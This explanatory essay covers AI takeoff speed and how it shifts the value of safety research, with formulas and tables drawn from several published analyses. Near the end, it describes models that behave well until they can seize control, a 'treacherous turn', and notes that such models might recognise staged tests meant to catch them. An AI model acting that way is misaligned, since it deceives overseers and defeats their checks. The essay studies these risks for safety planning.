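# How takeoff speed changes which AI safety preparations have leverage

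## What takeoff speed and leverage mean

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, regardless of when that transition begins. If the transition takes years, people can study powerful but still manageable systems and find and fix their flaws before more dangerous ones exist, but if it takes weeks, they have to rely mostly on what they prepared beforehand. Anyone who wants to make advanced AI less dangerous therefore needs some view of takeoff speed before deciding what to work on. Researchers have argued about it for well over a decade.

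Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Tom Davidson used this definition in a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he described superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at those tasks. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to. The worry behind most of this literature is that a misaligned superintelligence could permanently take control from people.

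Neither milestone has a precise boundary. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) sets a higher bar for AGI, defining it as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, does give a quantitative threshold for superintelligence. Its lead over the best humans must be twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

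A feedback loop could make the transition quick. AI research is cognitive work, so AI can do some of it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a progression in which a coding assistant might do 1% of the work of building the next AI, a later system half of it, and an AGI all of it, so that each generation brings the next one sooner. Training a model also takes far more computing power than running it, so a company able to train an AI researcher could immediately run a huge number of copies. But the loop won't necessarily keep speeding up progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, the outcome depends mainly on whether AI's research judgement improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last; otherwise, the acceleration fades until more chips arrive.

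### Where the clock starts and stops

The classic definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), measures takeoff speed by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In the same year, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used only two categories for roughly the same period. They called months, weeks or days fast, and years or decades slow. A three-year takeoff is thus moderate for Bostrom and slow for them. A textbook chapter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, counts even months as slow.

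A single line between fast and slow takeoff is more practical, since a government or laboratory can do a lot in three years and very little in three weeks. A fast takeoff lasts days to months. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades, during which people widely use powerful intermediate systems before the most dangerous ones exist.

Davidson's takeoff starts much earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary adjustments and could make them within a year if they treated it as a priority. "Automate" means that enough copies of the AI can also run to replace everybody who now does the work. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and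 by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. The world produces about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of that pays for human labour, so his starting point corresponds to about $10 trillion of extra output a year. He stops at 100% because he thinks AI could by then very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

So Davidson's takeoff ends about where Bostrom's begins. Davidson's best guess was that his own would take around three years and Bostrom's less than one. The same forecast can therefore sound leisurely or alarming, depending on which period a reader has in mind.

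In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by economic growth instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the roughly 3% the world is used to, so even a slow takeoff would be unprecedented. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a worse version of a thing is easier to build than a good one, and a worse version of AGI would have nearly as large an effect. Weaker systems should therefore have transformed the world before AGI exists. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff were picturing a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else.

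Under this test, the growth rate of AI output can decide whether a smooth takeoff counts as slow or fast. Suppose that AI output simply adds to what people produce, and that human output grows 3% a year. If AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output has almost caught up with human output. The total has grown about 2.2 times over the preceding four years, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year, the one-year doubling starts when AI produces only half as much as people do. The total has then grown only about 1.7 times over the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast. The AI Futures Project estimated that frontier AI companies' revenue was growing around 4.1 times a year in late 2025, and AI output growing at that rate would produce a fast takeoff. However, revenue is a loose proxy for output, and AI that makes human workers more productive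 would make a slow takeoff more likely.

A bigger problem than the test's fussy boundary is that it would never give a result if Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading proponent of fast takeoff, is right. Christiano had described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected that description of his view. His main view is that growth stays at about 5% a year and then everybody dies, so output would never double in a single year while people were alive to measure it.

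Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, turned this into a general objection to output measures. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. Growth lags AI capabilities by years, because somebody must first design products, build factories and displace established firms. Winning a political struggle may take less time, and persuading a government that the existing safeguards are good enough may take less still.

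He imagined a future in which AI does more and more office and research work for several years. The public is alarmed, weaker systems fail visibly, and many laboratories are nearly tied for the lead. But robots and factories lag far behind, and the world economy is still growing at 3% when an AI capable of taking control appears. Research accelerates shortly afterwards, and growth jumps to 300%. This takeoff is fast by the output test but slow by the share of cognitive work that AI could do, and people had years of relevant experience with weaker systems.

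Kokotajlo also describes the reverse case, in which a government requisitions a country's computing centres and trains an AGI so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. The AGI is too expensive to change the economy much, but clever enough to neutralise those who might have stopped it. Economic output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow, but by then the warning time that a slow takeoff seems to offer has gone unused or never existed.

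His historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output took off only in the following two centuries. The example is weakened by the fact that growth in the conquering countries had already picked up. Britain's population more than doubled between 1500 and 1700, so people tracking a better-chosen statistic might have had some warning. The logical point still holds, because the abilities that raise output need not arrive at the same time as the abilities that determine who is in control.

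Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the things that make it valuable, such as warning shots (visible, survivable failures that show people a larger danger), widespread concern about the risk, and several competing projects with different kinds of AI. This definition captures what people care about, but it assumes that a longer takeoff would bring warnings that people heed, which should stay an open question. Clock time is a cruder measure, but it doesn't make that assumption.

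Ajeya Cotra, writing in Planned Obsolescence, uses another outward sign, progress in physical technology. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, each calendar year will then bring. On the fast view, AI improves itself in software for some months while the physical world hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop needs robots and automated chip factories before it gets going, so physical progress speeds up earlier and more gradually, though it still leads to an unrecognisable world within years. Many people who doubt the danger expect neither, and think automated science will make research modestly faster or merely keep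 it from stagnating.

Cotra's yardstick shows why takeoff speed matters to people outside the laboratories. A six-month lead in AI makes little difference if it gives a few extra months of weapons development, but it could decide a war if it gives centuries' worth. Like the output test, the yardstick lags, and on the fast view it shows almost nothing until superintelligence has already arrived.

### Speed, continuity and arrival date

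Speed is easy to confuse with continuity. A continuous takeoff has no large jumps between one system and the next, but it can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. If ability on some scale doubled every month, no system would be more than twice as able as the previous month's, but after ten months the newest would be about a thousand times as able as the first.

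*"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to calling a smooth takeoff slow, as many writers do, because it may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. If progress is smooth, mediocre AI already helps to build better AI, and the help accumulates, whereas if progress comes in a jump, AI contributes little to AI research until near the end. Whether a takeoff looks smooth also depends on what one is watching. Cotra notes that on her fast view the abilities of AI systems would climb rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029, while people watching physical technology would see almost no change and then a great deal all at once.

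The arrival date, which the literature usually calls "timelines", is when the takeoff begins. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts such a date in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The forecast is for when AI will automate AI research. METR treats the time from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence as a separate question, which the model does not address.

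A takeoff can start early or late, and it can be fast or slow. Four imagined futures cover these combinations. Their dates and much of their background follow the scenarios in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

| | Fast passage | Slow passage |
|---|---|---|
| Early start | A leading American company automates its AI research at the end of 2027. Better software alone carries its systems to superintelligence by spring. Most governments still make little use of AI, and no binding treaty exists. | The same company automates its research at the same date, but progress soon has to wait for new chips and new chip factories. For six years ministries, firms and safety researchers employ AI of about human ability. |
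| Late start | AI has worked throughout the economy for years without matching the best researchers. In 2045 a laboratory finds the missing algorithm, runs it on the enormous stock of chips that already exists, and has superintelligence within weeks. | Chinese and American companies automate AI research within months of each other in 2045. Further progress depends on chip production and takes ten years, in a world long accustomed to AI. |

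Forecasters rarely give the four cells equal weight. Forethought expects a later start to go with a slower takeoff, for two reasons. First, AI can improve AI through better software, better chip designs or more chip factories, and AI will probably automate the faster of these feedback loops earlier. Second, if each gain in intelligence is hard and expensive, takeoff will start later and take longer. Cotra agrees that slower takeoffs will probably start later.

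Davidson's model gives a more mechanical version of the argument. It measures AI systems by the "effective compute" used to train them, which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If AGI needs a thousand times more effective compute than the largest training run so far, the gap between a system that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI must be less than a thousandfold. The largest training run would probably also still be using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so a developer could cover much of the gap by using a larger share. So if AGI is easy to build, it tends to arrive early and takeoff tends to be fast.

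Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the same two-by-two table in the company's 2023 statement but linked timing and speed the opposite way. He expected an early start to make a slow takeoff more likely because it would leave less of a "compute overhang", a stock of chips that a new method could use at once. The two arguments concern different obstacles. If the obstacle is too little computing power, a late start probably means a slow takeoff. But if it is a missing idea, chips accumulate in the meantime, and the idea could take effect very suddenly when it comes.

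Takeoff date and speed are worth varying separately even if they are firmly correlated. Comparing an early, fast takeoff with a late, slow one changes both the time available before takeoff and the time available during it, so the comparison can't show which of them made a given preparation worthwhile. Forethought observes that outreach to school and university students is worth much less if AI research is automated by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The date matters here because outreach has a long lead time, meaning the time from the start of a preparation until it is usable, and a few more months of takeoff would hardly help. By contrast, the value of employing AI researchers on safety problems depends on how long AI stays at a level where it is both useful and controllable, whether that period begins in 2027 or in 2045.

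### Leverage

Forethought uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario occurs, leaving aside how probable the scenario is. Put in terms of a single unit of extra effort, such as one more researcher or one more million dollars, it is the expected good which that unit does in that scenario. The probability enters afterwards:

expected good = P(fast) × leverage if fast + P(slow) × leverage if slow

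Suppose a project would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points in a fast takeoff and by 0.5 points in a slow one, and that the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%. The fast scenario contributes 0.2 points to the expected reduction and the slow one contributes 0.45. The project has four times as much leverage in a fast takeoff, but most of its expected benefit comes from the slow scenario because that scenario is much more likely. Two people who agree about leverage can therefore choose different work because they disagree about how likely a fast takeoff is.

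Leverage also differs from danger. Extra effort may do little good if a scenario is fairly safe anyway, if plenty of other people will deal with it, or if it is close to hopeless. Leverage is highest when the outcome is in doubt and few others are working on the scenario. The same scenario can offer a lot of leverage to a researcher who can start tomorrow but less to a foundation that needs years to spend its money well.

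Forethought divides a strategy's value into two parts. The value of work against AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. The value of work to improve that future, for instance by preventing a small group from seizing power with AI's help, is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no AI takeover happens. Each kind of work therefore depends on the other going reasonably well. A good constitution for a world with superintelligence has no value if a misaligned system already controls that world, and preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator ends up in power.

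Takeoff speed can change how much risk a piece of work removes, how many others will be working on the same thing, and how well the rest of the world copes. If takeoff starts on the same date but happens faster, which preparations gain leverage, and which lose it?

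## The case for aiming early research at a fast takeoff

Today's safety research has more leverage if takeoff is fast, because others will then have little time to add to it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made this argument in a short, non-mathematical article, *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014).

Cotton-Barratt and Ord began with how much safety work people would do in each case. In a slow takeoff, dangerous AI would seem imminent for years, and worry about it would spread far beyond the few researchers who already had it. They could easily imagine public support at least as great as that for work on climate change, which they thought might produce perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done until then. In a fast takeoff, most of those newcomers would never start.

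Adding people doesn't always speed up research, because some steps depend on earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord granted that a few people working for a long time have some advantages over many people working briefly, but they expected the amount of extra work to matter more. A slow takeoff also leaves more time for steps that must happen in sequence.

The later work would also be better aimed. People who don't know what form AGI will take may spend years on something that turns out not to help, a problem Cotton-Barratt and Ord called nearsightedness. Researchers working during a slow takeoff would know much more about the systems they had to make safe, which could make their work several times more valuable.

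If takeoff is fast, an extra researcher today adds to a small effort, whereas a slow takeoff would mean adding to an enormous, better-informed one. As long as research has diminishing returns, the extra researcher makes more difference if takeoff is fast. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore advised safety researchers to generally focus on fast takeoffs. They described this advice as a hedge, and thought a slow takeoff much more desirable.

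The figure of hundreds is a guess based on a comparison with climate change, not on a study of how research fields grow. Public alarm might also lead to campaigns and regulation instead of technical research. Whether that matters depends on how quickly returns diminish, and working that out requires a formula.

### The argument as a formula

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives a rate of diminishing returns from ignorance about how hard a problem is. It treats a problem as having some fixed difficulty: people solve it once they have put in that much work, and get nothing before then. Nobody knows the difficulty of a problem like alignment, even to the nearest power of ten. Suppose that it lies somewhere between a lower limit x and an upper limit y, and that each power of ten in between is equally likely. The chance of success after W units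 of work is then

chance of success = ln(W/x) / ln(y/x)

As an invented example, suppose alignment needs between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and the true figure is equally likely to fall in each of the four powers of ten in that range. Each tenfold increase in work then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, which is 25% after 1,000 researcher-years and 75% after 100,000. Each doubling adds about 7.5 points wherever it starts, which is what people mean by logarithmic returns.

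One extra researcher-year adds b/W to the chance of success, where b = 1/ln(y/x), or about 0.11 in this example. The constant b measures tractability, meaning how much a given percentage increase in work improves the odds. Multiplying by the probability P that a scenario occurs gives

expected value of one extra unit = P × b/W

where W is all the work that people will do on the problem before they need the answer, if that scenario occurs. In the terms used earlier, b/W is the leverage. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used a formula of this kind to compare early and late arrival dates, and it works just as well for fast and slow takeoffs.

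Now suppose that the chance of a fast takeoff is 10%, that people will do 1,000 researcher-years of safety work if takeoff is fast and 100 times as much if it is slow, and that b is the same in both cases.

fast: 0.10 × b/1,000 = 0.0001 × b

slow: 0.90 × b/100,000 = 0.000009 × b

The researcher-year aimed at a fast takeoff has 100 times the leverage of the one aimed at a slow takeoff, but a slow takeoff is nine times as likely, so the expected value of the first is about 11 times as great.

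The comparison matters only when the two scenarios call for different research. If a result would help equally in both, its value is the sum of the two lines. The case for aiming at a fast takeoff is stronger if later work is better aimed than today's. If each later researcher-year were worth three of today's, a slow takeoff would bring the equivalent of 300 times as much work, and the advantage would grow to about 33 to 1.

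All of these numbers are invented, so the table shows how the answer changes as they vary. Each entry is the value of a unit of research aimed at a fast takeoff divided by the value of a unit aimed at a slow one.

| Total work if slow, relative to fast | 1% chance of fast takeoff | 10% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.0 | 11 | 43 |
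| 300 times | 3.0 | 33 | 130 |

If a fast takeoff has a 10% chance, research aimed at it is as valuable as research aimed at a slow takeoff when a slow takeoff would bring nine times as much work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's conclusion can therefore hold even if "hundreds" is a large exaggeration. But for someone who gives a fast takeoff only a 1% chance, the difference must be about a hundredfold for the two kinds of research to be equally valuable. W also includes work by AI, so it might be large in a fast takeoff too if AI could do a great deal of safety research within a few weeks.

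### What would reverse the result

Early work may be worth more than the hours that go into it, because it can attract newcomers or guide later researchers to better questions. In the example, aiming at a slow takeoff becomes the better choice once each early researcher-year is worth about 11 ordinary ones.

A small influence on a very large later effort is enough to reach that factor of eleven. A 1% increase in early work is ten researcher-years. If it made the 99,000 later researcher-years 0.1% more numerous or more productive, it would add the equivalent of another 99 researcher-years. Each early researcher-year would then count for about 11, and the two kinds of research would be roughly tied.

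Cotton-Barratt modelled the extreme version, in which a field grows exponentially because past work attracts more work. Raising the total so far by 1% then keeps it 1% higher than it would otherwise have been for as long as the growth lasts. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase does the same good whatever the total, so the amount of later work doesn't matter. If takeoff starts on the same date in both cases, the work done so far is also the same. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities, which favour the slow takeoff by nine to one.

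Cotton-Barratt thought his growth model was probably unrealistic, because in it interest keeps generating more interest without ever levelling off. The model also fits badly with the slow takeoff he and Ord described, in which most newcomers would come anyway because AI has become alarming. Still, about a tenth of the effect in his model is enough to erase an 11-to-1 advantage. So the influence of early work on later work is a more serious weakness in the argument than the exact number of newcomers.

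The result would also reverse if a fast takeoff made progress much harder. In the example, b in a fast takeoff would have to be below about 9% of its value in a slow one. Mere ignorance of the difficulty doesn't easily produce such a gap, because b depends only on how many powers of ten the difficulty might span. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that widening this range from three powers of ten to six only halves b. To reduce b to 9%, the range would have to be about 33 powers of ten.

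Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, reached a similar conclusion from a different starting point. His baseline is a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving each time they double the effort. A problem one-tenth as tractable would take about a thousand times the effort for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than this. He thinks a thousandfold increase in effort would give people a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture in mathematics.

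However, Kwa made exceptions for problems that may be impossible, problems that nobody has a way to attack, and problems whose returns are far from logarithmic. A fast takeoff could make a safety problem one of these exceptions. Suppose researchers need at least a year of experiments on nearly superhuman systems, but takeoff lasts a month. Earlier theoretical work can't replace those experiments, so b is close to zero no matter how few other people work on the problem.

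The Global Priorities Project describes a simpler case, in which a task of unknown difficulty includes a routine part known to require 1,000 units, so the first 1,000 units can't bring success by themselves. A commenter on Kwa's post gave Covid vaccines as an example. At the start of the pandemic, raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have barely changed the chance of vaccinating billions of people, because neither sum could have paid for distribution, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. The same commenter called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting assumption for people who know little about the structure of a problem. A very low b is therefore justified only if we know something definite about what safety requires and why a fast takeoff rules it out.

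A reader of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's article had raised a similar worry in the comments, asking whether their advice depended on how hard alignment is. The reader pictured the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. If a fast takeoff leaves people on the first flat part and a slow takeoff puts them on the steep part, extra work seems to do more good in a slow takeoff.

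The reply accepted that difficulty should change the answer, but only modestly. None of the available arguments about difficulty seemed very robust, so it was reasonable to consider a broad range of possibilities. The reply also accepted that the S-shaped curve is plausible if the horizontal axis is logarithmic. But each step along a logarithmic axis multiplies the amount of work, so a steep climb in the middle of the curve can still take a lot of work.

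For instance, suppose that going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and that going from 10 to 20 raises it from 6% to 9%. On a logarithmic scale, the curve is much steeper around 1,000. But the first gain takes 1,000 researcher-years and the second takes only ten, so each researcher-year adds about 30 times as much to the chance of success on the part of the curve that looks nearly flat.

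Each extra unit of work is worth more than the last only where each doubling of total work adds more than twice as much value as the previous doubling. This requires the curve of value against total work to be S-shaped on a linear axis. According to the reply, somebody could have good reasons to expect such a curve, but only if they understood the problem very well and were justified in their confidence that they did. Somebody with such reasons to think a fast takeoff nearly hopeless should aim their research at a slow one.

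### Choices that can change the speed

The formula takes the probability of a fast takeoff as given. That is reasonable for most individual research projects, but not for choices that could affect which kind of takeoff happens. So for strategy, Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead advised generally pushing for a slow takeoff whenever there is any chance to influence its speed.

Their main reason was the extra safety work. They also expected a slow takeoff to leave several developers with advanced AI, because companies would license copies of a commercial AGI and competitors would have time to catch up. They weren't sure this would be better overall, but they thought it would keep the balance of power closer to what it is now in the short term, which would give people more time to work on safety. The world would also depend less on any single system, so it would be less exposed to a "treacherous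 turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough.

The same invented numbers show why it would be a mistake to make strategic choices as if takeoff were certain to be fast. Anyone who did so would see no value in making a slow takeoff more likely. But the chance of success is 25% if takeoff is fast and 75% if it is slow, so moving one percentage point of probability from fast to slow raises the overall chance of success by half a point. Getting the same gain through research would take about 500 extra researcher-years before takeoff, or half as much again as all the work done in the fast scenario.

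Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example was neuromorphic AGI, which is modelled on the brain. They expected it to be much harder to understand and control than a system with a clearer internal structure. That would make it a bad kind of AGI to have in a fast takeoff, and people worried about safety had argued against it for this reason. But an AI that is hard to understand may also have trouble improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because they thought a slow takeoff would be much better, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer the brain-like approach.

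This example depends on a guess that opacity would slow self-improvement. An AI might improve its successors by running many experiments on them, without understanding their internal workings in detail. But the example shows that a preference for one technical approach over another can reverse once one considers how they affect takeoff speed.

Advising researchers to focus on fast takeoffs could also make a fast takeoff more likely. Safety researchers with this focus spend much of their time on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this was a sensible hedge, but worried that publicity about the method's power might encourage somebody to build such a system. They believed the safety community had already accepted the case for research on fast takeoffs, but were less sure it had given enough weight to making takeoff slower.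 Deliberately slowing AI development is a matter for governance and has its own difficulties.

### Leverage at different start dates

The published estimates of leverage from Cotton-Barratt and Forethought compare start dates, not takeoff speeds. In his 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within twenty years with AI that arrives in the five decades after that, using estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival is 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, and that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant if AI arrives early. They also expected the problem to receive ten times as much work in total if AI arrives late.

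Multiplying the three numbers gives 3.3, so extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival. In the model where work attracts more work, work on late arrival was instead about 1.5 times as valuable. Only five people estimated the difference in total work, and their estimates ranged from 1.4 times to 30 times. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth probably lay between his two models. He weakly favoured more work on early arrival, and warned that his conclusion depended quite a bit on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

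In his comparison, Cotton-Barratt treats averting a catastrophe as equally valuable in each scenario. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor drop that assumption in a 2026 Forethought note. They consider full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask how good the future would be in each case if people avoided an AI takeover.

To put numbers on this, MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of clearing four further hurdles in turn:

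- Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly all of the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, ruins civilisation's prospects.
- Enough of the people with power have values that would lead somewhere very good after careful reflection.
- Those people do reflect well and manage to cooperate with people who have other values.

The product of the four is roughly the chance that a world without an AI takeover reaches a nearly best possible future, and it multiplies the value of preventing a takeover.

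| AI research fully automated by the end of | Taylor's multiplier | MacAskill's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's figures are much lower mainly because he is more pessimistic about people's values. He gives some weight to the idea that only people who already have broad sympathy for utilitarianism would qualify. His probability estimates for the condition about values range from 14% to 20%, while Taylor's range from 55% to 65%. This difference has little effect on the comparison, which depends on the ratios between the figures for different dates.

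Taylor's multiplier for 2035 is 1.29 times her multiplier for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his. Aiming at 2027 therefore makes sense only if it would reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29% more than aiming at 2035 would on Taylor's numbers, or 54% more on MacAskill's. For example, a project that would cut the risk by 1 percentage point with a 2035 start would have to cut it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) with a 2027 start to do as much good. These thresholds don't account for how likely each date is.

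To justify aiming at 2045 instead of 2035, research aimed at 2045 would have to reduce risk by 93% more on Taylor's figures, or 58% more on MacAskill's. Taylor's 93% looks too high, because her four published probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Using 0.16 would lower the threshold to about 75%, and 2035 would still be the best of the three dates.

These estimates are subjective, and Taylor describes several of her inputs as "illegible guesses". She and MacAskill at first expected a later start to lead to a better future. They changed their minds during the exercise, partly because they had underestimated how much a later start raises the chance that China dominates. They admit that 2027 could easily have come out best if they had used a slightly different model or done the exercise on another day. They consider the ratios less important than the general point that one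 should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

Forethought gives different advice to researchers and funders. It considers it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the subject and can start at once would meet the threshold for focusing on 2027. If little time is left, skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before projects could grow and new researchers could learn the field, so Forethought advises them to concentrate on dates closer to 2035. For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, it tentatively favours focusing on a takeoff that starts around 2045, because people are more likely to avoid an AI takeover in that case.

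Other writers on arrival dates similarly distinguish work that helps soon from work that helps later. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that each person matters more if AI arrives early, because fewer others will get the chance to help, but that building a career or enlarging the safety community suits later dates. Ord (2026) defends slow projects in *Broad Timelines*, such as building new research fields and organisations. These may come too late if AI arrives soon, but he thinks they can do enough good if it arrives later to make up for that.

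### Which of these considerations concern speed

Forethought expects later takeoffs to be slower, so its three takeoff dates also differ in speed. We can sort its considerations by whether they would still apply if only the date or only the speed changed.

| | If takeoff is slower but starts on the same date | If takeoff starts later but is just as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's safety work | Governments and charities have longer to mobilise once takeoff has begun. | The field has more years to grow beforehand. |
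| Understanding | Institutions can use AI labour to study problems as they appear. | Science, philosophy and mathematics advance for another eight to eighteen years. |
| Risk of AI takeover | Weaker, trusted AI systems are more useful for monitoring and training stronger ones. | Dangerous systems are less likely to resemble today's, which learn a lot about human values from human writing. |
| Concentration of power | A sudden lead for one laboratory or government is less likely. | China is more likely to be ahead. |
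| Other catastrophes | Countries have more time to agree treaties, but also more time to see a rival pulling ahead and go to war. | The world spends more years exposed to war and engineered pandemics before superintelligence could help prevent them. |

Taylor's estimates for concentration of power show how much this sorting matters. With a 2027 start, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over other countries, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining such an advantage, and about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. Together, these put the risk at roughly 24%, leaving a 76% chance of avoiding the problem. By 2045, the American coup risk falls to 7% because takeoff is slower and the world is better prepared, but China's chance of a decisive advantage rises to 50%. The overall chance of avoiding the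 problem is almost unchanged, at 75%.

Changing only the speed gives a different answer. Keeping Taylor's other figures for 2027 but lowering the American coup risk to 7% raises the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power from 76% to about 89%. Preventing an AI takeover would then be about 17% more valuable in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, which would reduce the 11-to-1 advantage in the earlier example only to between 9 and 10 to 1. Even this calculation attributes the whole fall in coup risk to slower takeoff, although better preparation accounts for some of it. Taylor's other hurdles might also depend on speed, but her reasoning doesn't separate speed from date clearly enough to repeat the calculation for them.

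How long people have to build up resources depends mainly on when takeoff happens. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at those rates would make it between two and six times as large. However, if all safety work grows at the same rate, each contributor's share of the total stays the same, so with logarithmic returns there is no reason to prefer the later date. Waiting helps only people whose resources will grow faster than the field, or who will find better ways to use them.

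Takeoff speed matters to funders even if the start date is fixed. If takeoff starts in 2027 and lasts years, a foundation can keep hiring after it begins and may be able to pay for large amounts of AI labour under human control. If takeoff lasts weeks, only money it has already turned into working projects will help.

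## The case for finding what later researchers will neglect

Cotton-Barratt and Ord considered how much safety work other people would do in a slow takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, asked what kind of work they would do. Companies will solve some alignment problems because their products won't sell otherwise. Early researchers gain little by solving those problems first, so they should look for the ones companies will neglect.

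In a fast takeoff, as Shlegeris pictured it, the danger of AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it already is. Few new people start working on the problem, so those who already worry about it should expect to do most of the alignment research themselves. As in any ordinary research field, they want a technical problem solved, so they try to solve it.

In a slow takeoff, weaker systems show many of AGI's problems before AGI exists, and industry puts a lot of people to work on them. Shlegeris expected these people to greatly outnumber the researchers who were already worried about AI risk, but feared that they would be careless in some ways and short-sighted in others. He described the relationship between the two groups as "a weird collaboration across time". An early researcher has to predict what will be obvious to whom, and when, in order to choose a good project.

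Shlegeris distinguishes fast from slow takeoff by what happens before AGI, whereas Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when AI reaches human level. Suppose AI spends ten years transforming the economy and then goes from human level to superintelligence in a month. The takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure, but industry would have had ten years to work on alignment. Shlegeris's advice for a slow takeoff would therefore apply to most of the problems in that future, except those that first appear at human level or above, because industry would have only a month to respond to them.

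### Two projects at two speeds

Shlegeris once thought that only people worried about alignment would come up with well-known alignment proposals such as debate and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In debate, two AI systems argue against each other while a person judges. In IDA, a person works with copies of a model to produce better answers than the model could give alone, developers train a new model to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats. By 2022 he expected developers to use simple versions of these methods by default. He wrote, with what he admitted was slight exaggeration, that "IDA is futurism, not a proposal". He thought the inventors of these methods had mainly worked out how far they could go.

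The simplest of these methods is to use AI models to help judge the output of other models. A company that trains a model to answer difficult questions needs a way to tell good answers from bad ones, and will already have models that can help. In a 2023 talk, Shlegeris said that almost everybody would have thought of this without help from alignment researchers. He compared it to looking up a fact on Google before marking an answer correct.

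By contrast, a company has little commercial reason to work on the problem of a model that behaves well until it has a real chance to seize control, since a fault that never shows in ordinary use doesn't drive away customers. Shlegeris illustrated the problem with *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter their father until he gives them his kingdom. Lear could have tested them by pretending to hand over power and watching what they did for a week. Developers can stage thousands of such false opportunities for an AI, but a capable model might recognise them, and Shlegeris thought that spotting a fake is in principle easier than constructing a convincing one.

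| | Leverage in a fast takeoff | Leverage in a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Using models to judge other models | High. Few other people will develop the method before somebody has to rely on it. | Low. Companies develop it for their own products, and early researchers can add most by finding out where it breaks down. |
| Catching a model that behaves well until it can seize control | High, if researchers can make progress without nearly superhuman models to study. | Still fairly high. Companies have little reason to work on it, and stronger models make better test subjects. |

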